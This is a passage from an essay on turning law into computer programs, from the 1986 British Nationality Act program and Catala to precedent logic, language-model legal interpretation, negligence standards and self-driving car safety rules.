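| **Both identified, neither qualifies** | not a citizen under section 1(2) | not a citizen | not a citizen |

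The difficulty remained after the repair, because the program now had to establish that a parent was *not* a British citizen. A person can be a British citizen in so many ways that the group could not write out a definition of not being one, so the program asked the user.

Sergot and colleagues also noticed that the program might have to withdraw a conclusion it had drawn from the provision. An infant whose parents are unknown is a citizen, but someone might trace the parents a year later and find that neither qualifies. The group found nothing in the Act about what should then happen to the child. Discovering this gap required no judgment about vague terms. The programmers noticed it because they had to specify what the computer should do, which is perhaps the best argument for translating a bill into logic before a legislature passes it. Home Office officials who had worked on drafting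 the Act made a similar point when the group showed them the program.

### What the program did with "good character"

The Act leaves several terms undefined, including "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge" of English. Sergot and colleagues expected these to be a complication, but found that they appear only at the lowest level of detail, after the program has worked through the defined terms above them. They took what they called the simplest approach, in which the program assumes that each vague term applies and attaches the assumption to its answer. For example, it concludes that an applicant qualifies on the assumption that she is of good character.

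The group treated discretion in much the same way. Section 3(4) lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month time limit to six years in special circumstances, if he thinks fit. They wrote one rule for the ordinary limit and another for the longer one, which also requires that the Secretary of State has decided to allow it.

A conditional answer is honest, since the program does not pretend to have assessed anyone's character. But it leaves the whole assessment to whoever reads the answer. COHUBICOL, in *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, warns that a user may interpret such a term differently from the courts, which alone can settle what it means. (COHUBICOL is a research project on computational law.)

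The approach also does not encode the law faithfully, because it leaves the question of good character open in every case, including settled ones. An applicant who has just served ten years in prison for fraud is not of good character on any view, and a faithful program would refuse her. The 1986 program would give her the same conditional answer as it would give a blameless schoolteacher.

Most applicants now prove their English with a certificate from an approved test or a degree taught in English, so a clerk can check that condition without talking to them. Good character is still a standard, and the Home Office publishes guidance telling caseworkers how to apply it.

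That guidance can change a great deal while the Act's requirement of good character stays word for word the same. Until February 2025, caseworkers generally disregarded an illegal entry more than ten years before the application. For applications made from 10 February 2025, the Home Office told them that they should normally refuse anyone who had entered illegally, however long ago. If a refugee arrived hidden in a lorry in 2008 and lived blamelessly afterwards, her arrival would not normally have counted against her in an application made in January 2025, but it would normally have been enough for a refusal if she had applied in March.

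The 1986 program would have needed no amendment, because it contained only the phrase "good character". A more useful program, with the ten-year limit written into it, would have immediately become wrong. Its programmers would also have had to decide whether they were encoding the Act or the guidance. If caseworkers follow the guidance and applicants can read it, on Kaplow's view the standard has become close to a rule. However, the guidance is the department's policy about the Act, and a court could find that the department has misread the Act. A program based on the guidance therefore predicts what the Home Office will do, which may differ from what the Act requires. The word "normally" is also difficult to encode, because it leaves room for exceptions that nobody has listed.

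### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, who had moved from computer science to the law school at Queen's University Belfast, attacked the project in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986). He accused the Imperial College team of having a muddled view of the legal process and argued that logic programming was not much use for law. He objected to the whole approach rather than to any particular rule in the program, because he thought nobody could write the law down as a set of axioms.

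Leith (2010) revisited the argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*. The builders of legal expert systems had assumed that law has a core of agreed rules, and that a technician could extract the rules and add an interpreter. Leith blames the first assumption partly on Hart. He thinks that law takes shape in confrontation, when one side's reading of a statute meets the other's, and he imagines two litigants showing a judge rival printouts, each claiming that the computer has found in his favour. Barristers he and a colleague had interviewed told them that knowing procedure was worth more than knowing the rules, and that very few cases were so clear that the choice of judge made no difference.

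Kowalski answered the criticism in *The Guardian* in April 1987, and according to Leith, Sergot still rejected most of it in 2002. The original paper already contained much of a reply. In it, Sergot and colleagues stressed that they were trying only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. They called the translated Act an axiomatic theory, but added that there is no rigorous way to justify the axioms and that programmers can only improve them by trial and error.

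This reply is sound as far as it goes, though the group had earlier claimed more. Leith quotes Sergot's 1982 claim that law expressed in logic "can function as a program which interprets the law", but a program that leaves every undefined term to the user does not interpret those terms.

Hart's complaint about the American realists could also be made about Leith's evidence, because barristers rarely see the easy cases. Peter, for example, would not need a barrister, because his citizenship follows from undisputed facts. Leith's objection is much stronger for the refugee in the lorry, whose lawyer would argue about what good character means and whether the guidance is lawful, and the program cannot help either side with those questions.

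### Several answers instead of one

Sergot and colleagues mentioned a more ambitious way to handle vague terms, which they had deliberately avoided. A programmer could study past decisions and write rules of thumb that connect a term such as "good character" with concrete facts, accepting that the rules would not cover every case. Trevor Bench-Capon and Sergot developed the idea in *Towards a Rule-Based Representation of Open Texture in Law* (1988), proposing that the rules could support arguments on both sides. The program would present the case for and against applying the term and leave the user to decide which was better. This is closer to Leith's picture of law and gives the user some help.

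Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, handle vagueness in the Italian Criminal Code differently, using answer set programming. This is a relative of Prolog in which one set of rules can have several solutions, each a consistent description of the case. Their main example is the distinction between robbery and theft by snatching, which depends partly on how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body. Nobody can measure this "adherence" objectively, so the programmers give it a range of levels, and the program returns one solution for each.

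Suppose, with invented thresholds, that there are four levels, and snatching an object counts as theft at levels 1 and 2 and as robbery at levels 3 and 4. With no evidence about how a woman was carrying her handbag, the program returns two solutions with theft and two with robbery. If a photograph then shows a wide gap between the bag and her waist, the user can add a constraint that excludes levels 3 and 4, which leaves only the solutions with theft. Dovier and colleagues suggest that a judge could reasonably accept a conclusion that holds in every solution, and should look further into one that holds in only a few.

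The program also records disagreements between courts. In 2008 Italy's highest court classified neck pain as an illness, so causing it could amount to the crime of personal injury. In 2022 a court in Bari held that it was only pain. Under one traditional maxim the higher court's ruling prevails, and under another the later ruling does, so the maxims conflict. The program reports a contradiction instead of choosing between the rulings, as a faithful encoding should.

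A range of levels is more informative than the single condition of 1986, but someone still has to decide how tight an attachment must be before snatching becomes robbery, which is the disputed question of law. The number of solutions with and without robbery also means very little, because dividing level 4 into three finer levels would produce four solutions with robbery instead of two, without any change to the theft. And a scale contains only the possibilities its designer thought of. Pulling out a hearing aid, or unclipping an insulin pump from its tube, may raise a question that is not about tightness.

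Such constraints are also easy to get wrong. The one that Dovier and colleagues print for the handbag photograph excludes levels *below* 2. Elsewhere they give level 4 to earrings locked to the earlobe, so a gap should exclude the high levels. The published constraint therefore appears to be reversed, and the solver would have applied it exactly as written.

### Catala and machine-checked law

Newer tools make such errors easier to catch. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language for legislation, in 2021. Statutes usually state a general rule and then add exceptions, often many pages later, and Catala lets a programmer write the code in the same form. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes its basic expression as a general rule with a condition, a result and a list of exceptions. If one exception applies, its result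 replaces the general one. If two apply, the program reports a conflict. If no exception applies and the general rule's condition is false, the program reports that it found no answer.

Take the £100 penalty for late tax returns, which does not apply to people with a reasonable excuse, and add an invented second exception that raises the penalty to £300 for anyone who is late three years running:

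| Case | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Late for the first time, no excuse** | none | £100 |
| **Late for the first time, in hospital** | excuse | £0 |
| **Late three years running, no excuse** | repeated lateness | £300 |
| **Late three years running, in hospital** | both | conflict |
| **First return, on time** | none, and the general rule does not apply | no answer |

In the fourth row, the law itself fails to specify which exception prevails. In the fifth, the programmer forgot to state that people who file on time owe nothing. A Prolog program can hide both problems. Programmers applying Catala to real legislation also found an error in the software that France's family benefits office used to calculate payments. But Catala detects conflicts between provisions, not doubts about the meaning of words such as "reasonable".

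Heydari and Leowald want to extend Catala and have a language model translate statutes and precedents into formal code. A small separate program, which they call the kernel, would check the code. It would reject code that applies an operation to the wrong kind of thing or leaves some input without a result. It would also use a solver to look for any case that breaks a stated condition, such as that nobody owes a negative amount of tax. The results of these checks would serve as rewards for training the model to translate better.

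Heydari and Leowald promise two levels of assurance. For provisions that only require calculation, such as deadlines, the kernel would prove that the answer follows from the formal rules. This would be useful because, according to a figure they cite, missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims against lawyers. For open-textured questions, the kernel would guarantee only that the argument covers every required step in the right order and that each step follows from the last. They have not yet tested the design against other systems. As evidence that it is feasible, they cite a study in which GPT-4.1, given a few examples, translated French tax law into Catala with valid syntax 88.8% of the time, though a program with valid syntax can still misstate the law.

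Heydari and Leowald's example of a calculation is the German Civil Code's rules on deadlines. If a letter arrives on 10 March and starts a period of one month, the first day counted is 11 March and the period ends on 10 April. They summarise the rule for the end of the period as the day corresponding to the day before "the trigger". That is right if the trigger is the first day counted. If a language model wrote a program that treated the letter's arrival as the trigger, the program would give 9 April, and a lawyer relying on it would think she had one day less than she did. The kernel could still prove the two conditions they list, that the deadline is never earlier than the trigger and that allowing for weekends never makes it earlier.

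They call this problem the specification gap. They propose testing the program against worked examples from legal commentaries, automatically generating many unusual cases, and printing the code beside the statute so that lawyers can compare them. The worked examples would probably catch the error about the letter. But no test will help if the letter dropped into an office mailbox at eleven at night and the lawyers disagree about whether it arrived that day.

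Heydari and Leowald's second example shows the opposite weakness in the structural check. The US Congress may regulate activities that substantially affect commerce between the states, and courts consider five factors to decide whether an activity does. A language model would assess each factor and give reasons, and the kernel would confirm that it had not skipped any. The kernel would also enforce a rule that if an activity is not economic, the other factors cannot save the law. Yet in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), one of the cases from which they take the test, the Supreme Court said it did not need to adopt such a categorical rule. A lawyer defending a federal statute could argue that the question was open, but the kernel would reject her argument as badly formed.

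The division between computable and open-textured law accurately describes what a machine can prove, but it does not sort provisions neatly into two groups. A deadline can depend on a disputed classification, and the order of steps in a legal test can be disputed too. It would be safer to apply the division to each step and have the program record who decided that a step was settled.

Heydari and Leowald expect the computable part to grow because each precedent settles a question that was open before. That is often true, but in one of their own examples, a federal appeals court had treated an earlier decision as settling that a certain kind of dredge was not a "vessel", and in 2005 the Supreme Court held that it was.

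### How much of a statute is open

Their argument also depends on a meaningful part of the law leaving no room for competing interpretations. They find this plausible but do not measure it. The 1986 project gives only a rough indication, because the group translated about two-thirds of the Act's pages, and those pages included "good character", a term open to interpretation.

Clement Guitton and colleagues tried to measure open texture more directly in *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024). They had 26 people mark the open-textured words in legal texts and compared the results in pairs. Agreement averaged about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Four readers flagged the clauses containing such words about as well as a much larger group did. An agency could therefore have a few people go through a statute before programming starts and get a fairly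 reliable list of places where the program will need human judgment.

The agency could not tell from such a list how often it would need to use judgment, because the number of open words is a poor guide to the number of doubtful cases. A clerk can confirm Peter's citizenship, and that of most children born in Britain, without considering "good character", but every adult who applies for naturalisation has to meet that requirement. Readers who agree that the phrase is open may still disagree about whether the refugee in the lorry is of good character.

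## The home office deduction and reasoning from past cases

A programmer may know which words in a statute are open and still not know how courts will apply them. Past decisions are the obvious place to look, and since the 1980s researchers have written programs that compare a new case with decided ones. One of the best known dealt with the US home office deduction. Self-employed people can deduct part of the cost of their home, such as rent and utilities, if they use some of it exclusively and regularly as their "principal place of business". Congress did not define that phrase when it enacted the rule in 1976.

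### *Commissioner v. Soliman*

Before 1976, people could deduct a home office whenever it was "appropriate and helpful" to their business, which let many of them deduct ordinary living expenses. After the wording changed that year, the Tax Court at first looked for the "focal point" of the business, meaning the place where customers received its goods or services. In a 1980 case about a woman who cooked food in her kitchen at home and sold it at a hot dog stand, the court held that the focal point was the stand.

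The U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Soliman* (1993) concerned Nader Soliman, an anaesthetist who worked at three hospitals, none of which gave him an office. He spent 30 to 35 hours a week with patients and another 10 to 15 in a spare bedroom, where he telephoned surgeons, kept his billing records and read medical journals. The Tax Court abandoned the focal point test and allowed his deduction because the office was essential to his work, he spent substantial time there, and he had nowhere else to do the paperwork. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one.

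The majority held that identifying a "principal" place requires comparing all the places where a person does business. The two main factors are the importance of the work done at each place and the hours spent there. The place where customers receive the service carries great weight, especially if the service needs a special facility such as a hospital. Whether the work at home is essential matters much less, since every step of a job is essential, and whether another office was available does not matter at all. The majority said it could not develop "an objective formula that yields a clear answer in every case". It added that some businesses have no principal place, and that a home office does not then qualify by default.

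Soliman lost on both importance and hours, so the justices did not have to say which counts for more. Justice Thomas, who agreed with the result, asked what a court should do if the hours were reversed, with 30 to 35 at home and only 10 at the hospitals. He said he was at a loss. Thomas would have kept the focal point test for nearly every case and weighed importance and hours only when customers received goods or services at several places including the home. His example was a jeweller who sells both at craft shows and by post from a home office. His version would be fairly easy to program:

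```
home_qualifies = no        if customers get the service only elsewhere
               = yes       if customers get the service only from the home
               = undecided otherwise
```

Thomas's test resembles the gate at the park, which handles the common cases and leaves the rest to the keeper. The majority's test needs an official to weigh the facts in many more cases, but Thomas's produces some crude results. For instance, he accepted that a man who owned several car dealerships and spent most of his time doing their books at home would get no deduction.

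The Journal of Accountancy reports that in practice courts turned to hours only when importance was inconclusive. That helps with the reversed hours, but someone still has to decide when importance is inconclusive. The Tax Adviser describes the case of a musician who practised at home for much longer than she performed elsewhere. The appeals court thought it would be "wooden" to treat a musical performance as the delivery of a service, so it compared the hours and allowed the deduction.

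### The amendment of 1997 and the flat rate

In 1997 Congress added a sentence to the statute, which appears in GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*. A principal place of business now includes a place that the taxpayer uses for administrative or management activities, provided there is no other fixed location where he does a substantial amount of them. The change applied from 1999, and people who do not meet the new condition can still try to qualify under *Soliman*:

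```
home_qualifies IF exclusive_use AND regular_use
               AND ( (admin_at_home AND NOT substantial_admin_elsewhere)
                     OR principal_under_soliman )
```

The amendment reversed the result for people like Soliman. The IRS's *Publication 587 (2025), Business Use of Your Home* gives the example of Taylor, an anaesthetist who works at three hospitals and does the paperwork at home. Taylor qualifies, even though one hospital offers a shared office. A plumber who keeps his books only at home also qualifies, although he does nearly all his plumbing in customers' houses.

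These cases became easy because Congress chose a condition that people can usually check without comparing the importance of different kinds of work. But some of the condition's words are also open to interpretation. According to the IRS, occasional and minimal paperwork at another fixed location does not disqualify a home office. That leaves a shopkeeper in doubt if she does her accounts at home but spends every Friday afternoon ordering stock at the shop. The scope of "administrative" is also unclear. Taylor reads medical journals and prepares treatments in the room at home, as well as doing billing there, and the IRS does not explain whether reading a journal is administration.

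The flat rate of 2013 dealt with a different problem. Under the ordinary method, a taxpayer works out what the home costs to run and deducts the share that belongs to the office. Under the optional method, the calculation is

deduction = $5 × min(area in square feet, 300)

so the most anyone can deduct is $1,500. The deduction also cannot exceed what the business earns from the use of the home after its other expenses. Suppose someone has a 200-square-foot office in a 2,000-square-foot home that costs $24,000 a year. The ordinary method gives a tenth of the cost, $2,400, and the flat rate gives $1,000. Some people will accept the smaller sum to avoid keeping the records. IRS (2013) estimated that the option would save 1.6 million hours of paperwork a year. Nearly 3.4 million taxpayers had claimed the deduction for 2010, so the estimate comes to about 28 minutes for each of them.

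Floor area is a proxy for cost here, and it does not determine who qualifies. The IRS's *Simplified option for home office deduction* states that the criteria for claiming the deduction are the same under both methods. A lawyer who writes briefs in a den that her family also uses for recreation cannot claim it under either. Even the area is not always simple to measure, because only space that the taxpayer uses exclusively and regularly for business counts.

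### Gardner's program and CABARET

Anne Gardner's *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning* (1987) describes a program that tried to recognise when a legal question needs a lawyer. The program analysed contract problems like those in law school exams, about whether an exchange of messages had produced an offer and an acceptance. Gardner relied on Hart's distinction between core and penumbra, and meant the program to answer the easy questions and flag the hard ones.

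Gardner gave the program the legal rules on forming contracts, everyday knowledge of what words mean, and simple patterns of facts representing decided cases. When a rule contained a term that no other legal rule defined, the program looked for an answer in the term's ordinary meaning, then compared the facts with the patterns. If ordinary meaning gave an answer and no pattern supported the opposite one, the program treated the question as easy. If there was no answer, or the patterns conflicted, it treated the question as hard and followed both possibilities.

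Gardner's main test was an examination problem in which two traders exchange messages about a carload of salt. The program set out the different ways of reading the messages, such as treating an early one as an offer or only as an enquiry. This shows that the method can find points that law teachers had planted, but it is weaker evidence about real disputes, where nobody has simplified the facts. The program could also classify a question as easy simply because she had not given it the case that made the question hard.

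CABARET used the home office deduction itself. Edwina Rissland and David Skalak described it in *CABARET: Rule Interpretation in a Hybrid Architecture* (1991). It had two parts, one that applied the conditions in the statute as rules and one that compared the taxpayer with those in past cases. A controller switched between them. For example, if a taxpayer met every condition except one, the controller would search for a similar taxpayer who had won without meeting it. If the taxpayer met all the conditions, it could use past cases to check the result. What it looked for depended on which side it was arguing:

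| | Taxpayer meets the conditions | Taxpayer misses a condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Arguing for the deduction** | find similar taxpayers who won | find taxpayers who won without that condition |
| **Arguing against it** | find taxpayers who met the conditions and lost | find similar taxpayers who lost |

Rissland and Skalak demonstrated CABARET on real disputes, including *Weissman v. Commissioner* (1984). David Weissman was a philosophy professor who did about 80% of his work at home because his college gave him only a shared office. The case suits the program because the Tax Court refused the deduction and an appeals court allowed it, so both sides had serious arguments. A lawyer can compare the program's arguments with the judges'. CABARET mainly produced arguments for someone else to assess, much as Bench-Capon and Sergot had proposed for vague terms in 1988. The demonstration does not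 measure how often the program would pick the winner.

### Horty's ranking of reasons

CABARET could find a case for each side, but it did not establish whether either case bound the court. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) and *The Logic of Precedent* (2025), the philosopher John Horty develops a proposal by Grant Lamond into an exact account of when a precedent binds.

Horty describes a case by its factors, which are features that favour one side or the other. For example, Soliman treated his patients away from home, which counted against him. The court decides for one side and gives as its reason some or all of the factors in that side's favour. In doing so, it ranks that reason above all of the losing side's factors together, and therefore above any smaller group of them. A later court can decide as it likes, as long as its ranking does not contradict an earlier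 one.

It follows that a later court must decide for the side that won the earlier case if both of these hold:

earlier winning reason ⊆ that side's factors now

other side's factors now ⊆ other side's factors then

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". So the whole winning reason must be present again, and the losing side must have no new factors. If the court decided the other way, it would be ranking a group of factors above a reason that already outranks them.

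The table applies this to *Soliman* and two invented doctors, under the law before the amendment. It simplifies the opinion into six factors.

| | For the deduction | Against the deduction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soliman** | home work is essential; regular hours at home | treats patients elsewhere; needs a special facility; more hours elsewhere | refused |
| **Surgeon** | home work is essential | treats patients elsewhere; needs a special facility; more hours elsewhere | must be refused |
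| **Second anaesthetist** | home work is essential; regular hours at home; more hours at home | treats patients elsewhere; needs a special facility | open |

The court must deny the surgeon the deduction, because everything that counted against Soliman also counts against her, and she has only one of the two factors that were not enough for him to win. The second anaesthetist is like the doctor Thomas imagined, but with the hours reversed. She has a factor that Soliman lacked, and no court in the example has ranked it against treating patients elsewhere, so the court may decide either way.

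Suppose the court allows her deduction, and the only reason it gives is that she works more hours at home. That reason now outranks the two factors against her. If a radiologist with the same factors comes to court next year, he must win, although his case could have gone either way before hers was decided.

### Whether precedent closes the open area

Heydari and Leowald argue from this that open texture narrows as precedents accumulate. They apply Horty's account to Hart's park example. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because it can reach speeds dangerous to people on foot, even though people ride it for recreation. An equally fast motorised scooter must then be prohibited too. Whether an ambulance is prohibited remains open, because no court has weighed its emergency function against the danger.

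The six home office factors give a rough measure of the narrowing. They combine in 48 ways, because a person may spend more hours at home, more hours elsewhere or equal hours at each, and each of the other four factors may be present or absent. In 33 of these combinations, at least one factor favours each side. If the reason for the decision in *Soliman* was that Soliman treated patients elsewhere and needed a special facility, the case settles six of the 33. The second anaesthetist's case settles another 12, which leaves 15 open.

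Now suppose that doctors start treating some patients by video from home, and the courts accept this as a factor in favour of the deduction. With seven factors, there are 73 combinations in which each side has something in its favour. The two precedents settle 30 of them, so the number of open combinations rises from 15 to 43. The combinations that were already settled remain settled, but a doctor who would certainly have lost under *Soliman* may now have an arguable case if she sees even a few patients by video. Precedent reduces the number of open combinations only while the list of factors stays the same, and Waismann used his cat example to show that nobody can complete such a list.

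Higher courts and legislatures can overturn a ranking of factors, even when a program's list of factors is fixed. In 1990 the Tax Court held that an essential home office, substantial hours and the lack of other space together outweighed the work at the hospitals. In 1993 the Supreme Court reversed the result and removed the lack of other space from the list. Congress changed the law again in 1997. A program that had learned the 1990 ranking would have been wrong by 1993, and one that had learned the 1993 ranking would have been wrong about most doctors like Soliman from 1999. Rissland and Skalak published CABARET between the 1990 and 1993 decisions.

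A lower court cannot overrule *Soliman*, but it can distinguish it by pointing to a difference that justifies another result. Under Horty's account, a court may do this whenever the new case adds a factor favouring the side that lost the earlier one. That seems right, but Horty takes the list of factors as given. If a court could treat the colour of the office walls as a factor, no precedent would be binding. A short fixed list would exclude irrelevant differences like this, but it would also make the court ignore some that matter. Somebody has to decide which differences are relevant, and the two sides often disagree about this.

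Labelling the facts needs judgment too. A clerk would have to decide whether the work at home was essential, or whether a musician "treats customers elsewhere" when she plays in a concert hall. The labels also leave out degree. A surgeon who spends 21 hours at the hospital and 20 at home gets the same label, "more hours elsewhere", as Soliman, who spent at least twice as long with his patients as in his home office.

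Someone also has to identify the reason for each decision. The majority in *Soliman* discussed the hospitals first and then said that the hours further supported its conclusion. If the hours were part of the reason, the case does not bind a court dealing with a surgeon who divides her time equally between home and hospital. If they were only extra support, the case binds the court, which must deny her the deduction. Two careful readers of the opinion could therefore enter different reasons and get different answers from the same program.

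Once it has the labels, such a program meets two of the three requirements for a faithful encoding: it gives the answer when precedent forces one, and it marks the cases that remain open. It fails the third because the labels already contain much of the judgment. There may also be fewer useful precedents than the theory needs. The Supreme Court said that appellate courts could give only limited guidance on home offices and should largely defer to whoever finds the facts. Many decisions will therefore depend on the details of one business and rank few factors against each other.

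### Language models and courts' reasons

Language models can help read the cases. In 2021 Šavelka and Ashley used them to find sentences in judgments that help explain a legal term. In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025), Luo, Huang and colleagues extracted the reasons that Chinese courts gave for applying or refusing to apply 16 vague terms. One was "dwelling"; theft from a dwelling usually carries a heavier sentence than ordinary theft.

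Their system, ATRIE, searches judgments from 1985 to 2021 for those that cite the relevant article and use the term in the section explaining the court's legal reasoning. A language model picks out the judgments that discuss the term in detail, copies the sentences that give the court's reason, and records whether the court applied the term. Courts had applied the terms more than ten times as often as they had refused to, perhaps because prosecutors bring only strong cases, so the researchers used only some of the positive examples. The model used 2,642 extracted reasons to write a guide to each term, with an analysis, positive and negative examples, and advice on using discretion.

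To test the guides, Luo and colleagues gave a model the facts of other cases and asked whether the term applied. In one case, a man visited a prostitute at her home and then stole from her. The court held that the place was not a dwelling, because she used it for prostitution rather than family life and it was not sufficiently closed to outsiders. The model classified it as a dwelling when it had no guide, but reached the court's answer when given the ATRIE guide.

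The table gives the results for the larger of the two models tested. The macro F1 score gives equal weight to "applies" and "does not apply".

| Help given to the model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 71.4% | 61.4 |
| **Official interpretations by China's highest court** | 72.1% | 66.5 |
| **Interpretations by legal professionals** | 72.1% | 65.3 |
| **Guide the model wrote without reading cases** | 72.4% | 67.2 |
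| **ATRIE guide** | 75.0% | 70.9 |

The accuracy figures overstate how well the model did, because the term applied in about two-thirds of the test cases and a program that always answered yes would have scored about 67%. The rise in macro F1 is better evidence that the guides helped, since it shows that the model got better at recognising when a term does not apply. Macro F1 fell more when the researchers removed the example cases from the guides than when they removed the analysis or the advice on discretion, which fits the view that vague terms get much of their content from decided cases. The model was still wrong about a quarter of the time, but the cases were difficult because the researchers had chosen ones in which the court discussed the term at length. Newer models might do better.

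Two legal experts also rated the guides out of ten. They gave ATRIE a slightly higher average than the professionals' interpretations (7.21 against 7.02), mostly because its guides were more comprehensive and easier to read. But they rated the professionals higher on accuracy (7.68 against 7.18), which matters most to someone relying on a guide. Luo and colleagues suggest that experts could revise the model's draft, and that judges should still make the final decision.

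A language model also produced the test's answer key, by reading what each court had decided. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found the answers highly accurate. A harder problem is that the facts in the test came from the judgments. A judge usually writes up the facts knowing the outcome, and may include the detail about prostitution because it turned out to matter. A clerk with a new file, by contrast, has to work out which details are relevant.

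ATRIE reduces the work of finding reasons, but it does not rank them as Horty's account requires. Its guides are prose, so another model or a person still has to decide a new case that has features of both the positive and the negative examples. ATRIE also collects cases by matching words, which does not separate decisions that still bind from those that a later court or statute has displaced. A guide to "principal place of business" made this way could combine the Tax Court's reasons from 1990 with the Supreme Court's from 1993, unless someone first removed the decisions that were no longer good law.

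## Reasonable care in driving

In the United States, a driver who injures someone is usually liable if he failed to take reasonable care, and a jury normally decides whether his care was reasonable. A court can rank the factors in a case only if it gives reasons. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so thousands of verdicts on similar accidents may leave the standard as open as ever. Judges have occasionally tried to fix what care requires in a recurring situation. The designers and regulators of automated cars now face the same task, since they must decide in advance how much distance one car should leave behind another.

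### Stopping at the railway crossing

In *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the death of Nathan Goodman, who drove his truck onto a railway crossing in daylight and was hit by a train going at least 60 mph. His widow sued the railroad, which argued that his own carelessness had caused his death. By the Court's account, Goodman knew the crossing and had slowed to 5 or 6 mph. His widow argued that a building beside the line had blocked his view until he was about 20 feet from the first rail.

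The jury found for her, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver must stop for the train because the train will not stop for him. If he cannot otherwise be sure whether one is dangerously near, he must stop and get out of his vehicle, though Holmes thought drivers would seldom have to do more than stop and look. The court also held that juries should not decide what due care requires where judges can lay down something clear. Holmes was turning a standard into a rule:

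```
careless(driver) IF NOT sure_no_train_near(driver)
                 AND NOT (stopped(driver) AND got_out(driver))
```

The rule in *Goodman* lasted less than seven years. John Pokora, who sold ice in Springfield, Illinois, was driving across four railway tracks to collect a load. A row of box cars on the first track blocked his view to the north. He had stopped, looked and listened, and heard neither bell nor whistle, but a passenger train hit him on the second track. The lower courts relied on *Goodman* to rule against him without letting a jury decide. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back.

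Justice Benjamin Cardozo considered what would have happened if Pokora had obeyed Holmes. The two tracks were only eight feet apart, and trains overhang their rails, so the front of the truck could have been in danger before Pokora could see past the box cars. To look properly, he would have had to leave the truck and walk ahead. If he left it on the first track, someone might shunt the box cars into it, and if he left it near the kerb, he would have further to walk back. A train at 30 mph covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so one out of sight when he looked could reach the crossing as he drove over it.

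Getting out to look was therefore an uncommon precaution, probably useless and sometimes dangerous. Cardozo argued that courts should take rules of conduct from everyday experience, and should impose one only where breaking it is so obviously careless that reasonable people could not disagree. He left unusual situations to the jury. He still accepted some rules, such as that a driver must look from his seat if looking would help. He agreed that Goodman had been careless, because the train had been plainly visible for the last eighteen feet. Some state courts went further than either justice and required drivers to stop at every crossing, however clear the view.

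Like the cost model, Cardozo's argument favours writing rules for common situations. Drivers follow other cars all day, so there is plenty of experience from which to derive a safe distance. A rule for crossing a railway behind a row of parked box cars would have little experience behind it, because very few people have had to do it.

### The Hand formula and ordinary judgment

Judge Learned Hand proposed a general method in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was away. Someone is careless if he omits a precaution and

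B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. The formula asks people to take the precautions that are worth their cost.

Suppose that getting out at a crossing would prevent any collision, and that the delay would cost the driver and the people waiting behind him a total of 40 cents (all figures here are invented). If staying in his seat carries a 1 in 20 million chance of a death, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million, then P × L is 50 cents, which is more than the cost of the delay, so he is careless to stay in his seat. If the chance is 1 in 30 million, P × L is only 33 cents, so staying in his seat is not careless.

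A computer can do this arithmetic, but somebody has to supply the figures. The probability, P, depends on whether one counts all crossings, only those where box cars block the view, or only those where box cars block the view and a passenger train is due. Each choice gives a different P, and nobody has measured most of them. Someone must also put a price on a death. The formula also tests only one precaution at a time, so even if it was reasonable for the driver to stay in his seat, he may have been careless not to send a passenger ahead. Hand had written in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that such quantities cannot in practice be estimated. If a jury supplies all three, it has already made the judgment that the program was supposed to make. The formula is still useful for showing whether a fact calls for more or less care. For example, a driver with a tanker of petrol should take more care at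 a crossing than one with a load of ice.

Ordinary people do not seem to use the formula. Jaeger (2021) writes that there is still no consensus on what reasonableness means in accident law, and one old dispute is whether it means what people commonly do or what they ought to do. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, compared people's estimates of the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of various things. The reasonable amount tended to fall between the other two, and he concluded that people use a hybrid of the common and the good. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, reviews later evidence that counts against the idea that people carry out an intuitive cost-benefit analysis, and against the idea that they apply a demanding moral ideal.

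These findings matter more here than surveys did for the sign at the park gate, because the people who decide negligence cases are ordinary people. Still, a juror hears evidence and instructions from a judge, and knows that someone has been hurt, while a volunteer filling in a questionnaire usually does not. (Researchers have also tried using language models to predict judgments of reasonableness.)

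Suppose drivers on a motorway leave an average gap of 1.2 seconds, and people think the ideal gap is 2.5 seconds. If Tobia is right, jurors might call a gap of 1.8 seconds reasonable. Software that imitated recorded traffic would learn a gap of about 1.2 seconds, and software that followed safety advice might keep 2.5, so neither would match the jurors' judgment. The reasonable gap could also change without anyone amending a law. If automated cars kept longer gaps and human drivers copied them, the average would rise, and jurors' expectations would probably rise with it.

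### A formula for following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed a mathematical version of the duty of care. They wanted a guarantee of safety that did not depend on counting crashes. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assumed that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. A company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate that, and would have to start again whenever it changed the software.

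The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model is based on the observation that nobody could drive while preparing for the worst that every other driver might do. A careful driver therefore makes reasonable assumptions about other people. RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers and applies them to five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind.

To obey that rule, a car needs a safe distance from the car in front. RSS imagines that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car keeps accelerating during its response time, and then brakes at no less than a certain rate until it stops. The distance is safe if the cars would not collide even then. The minimum is

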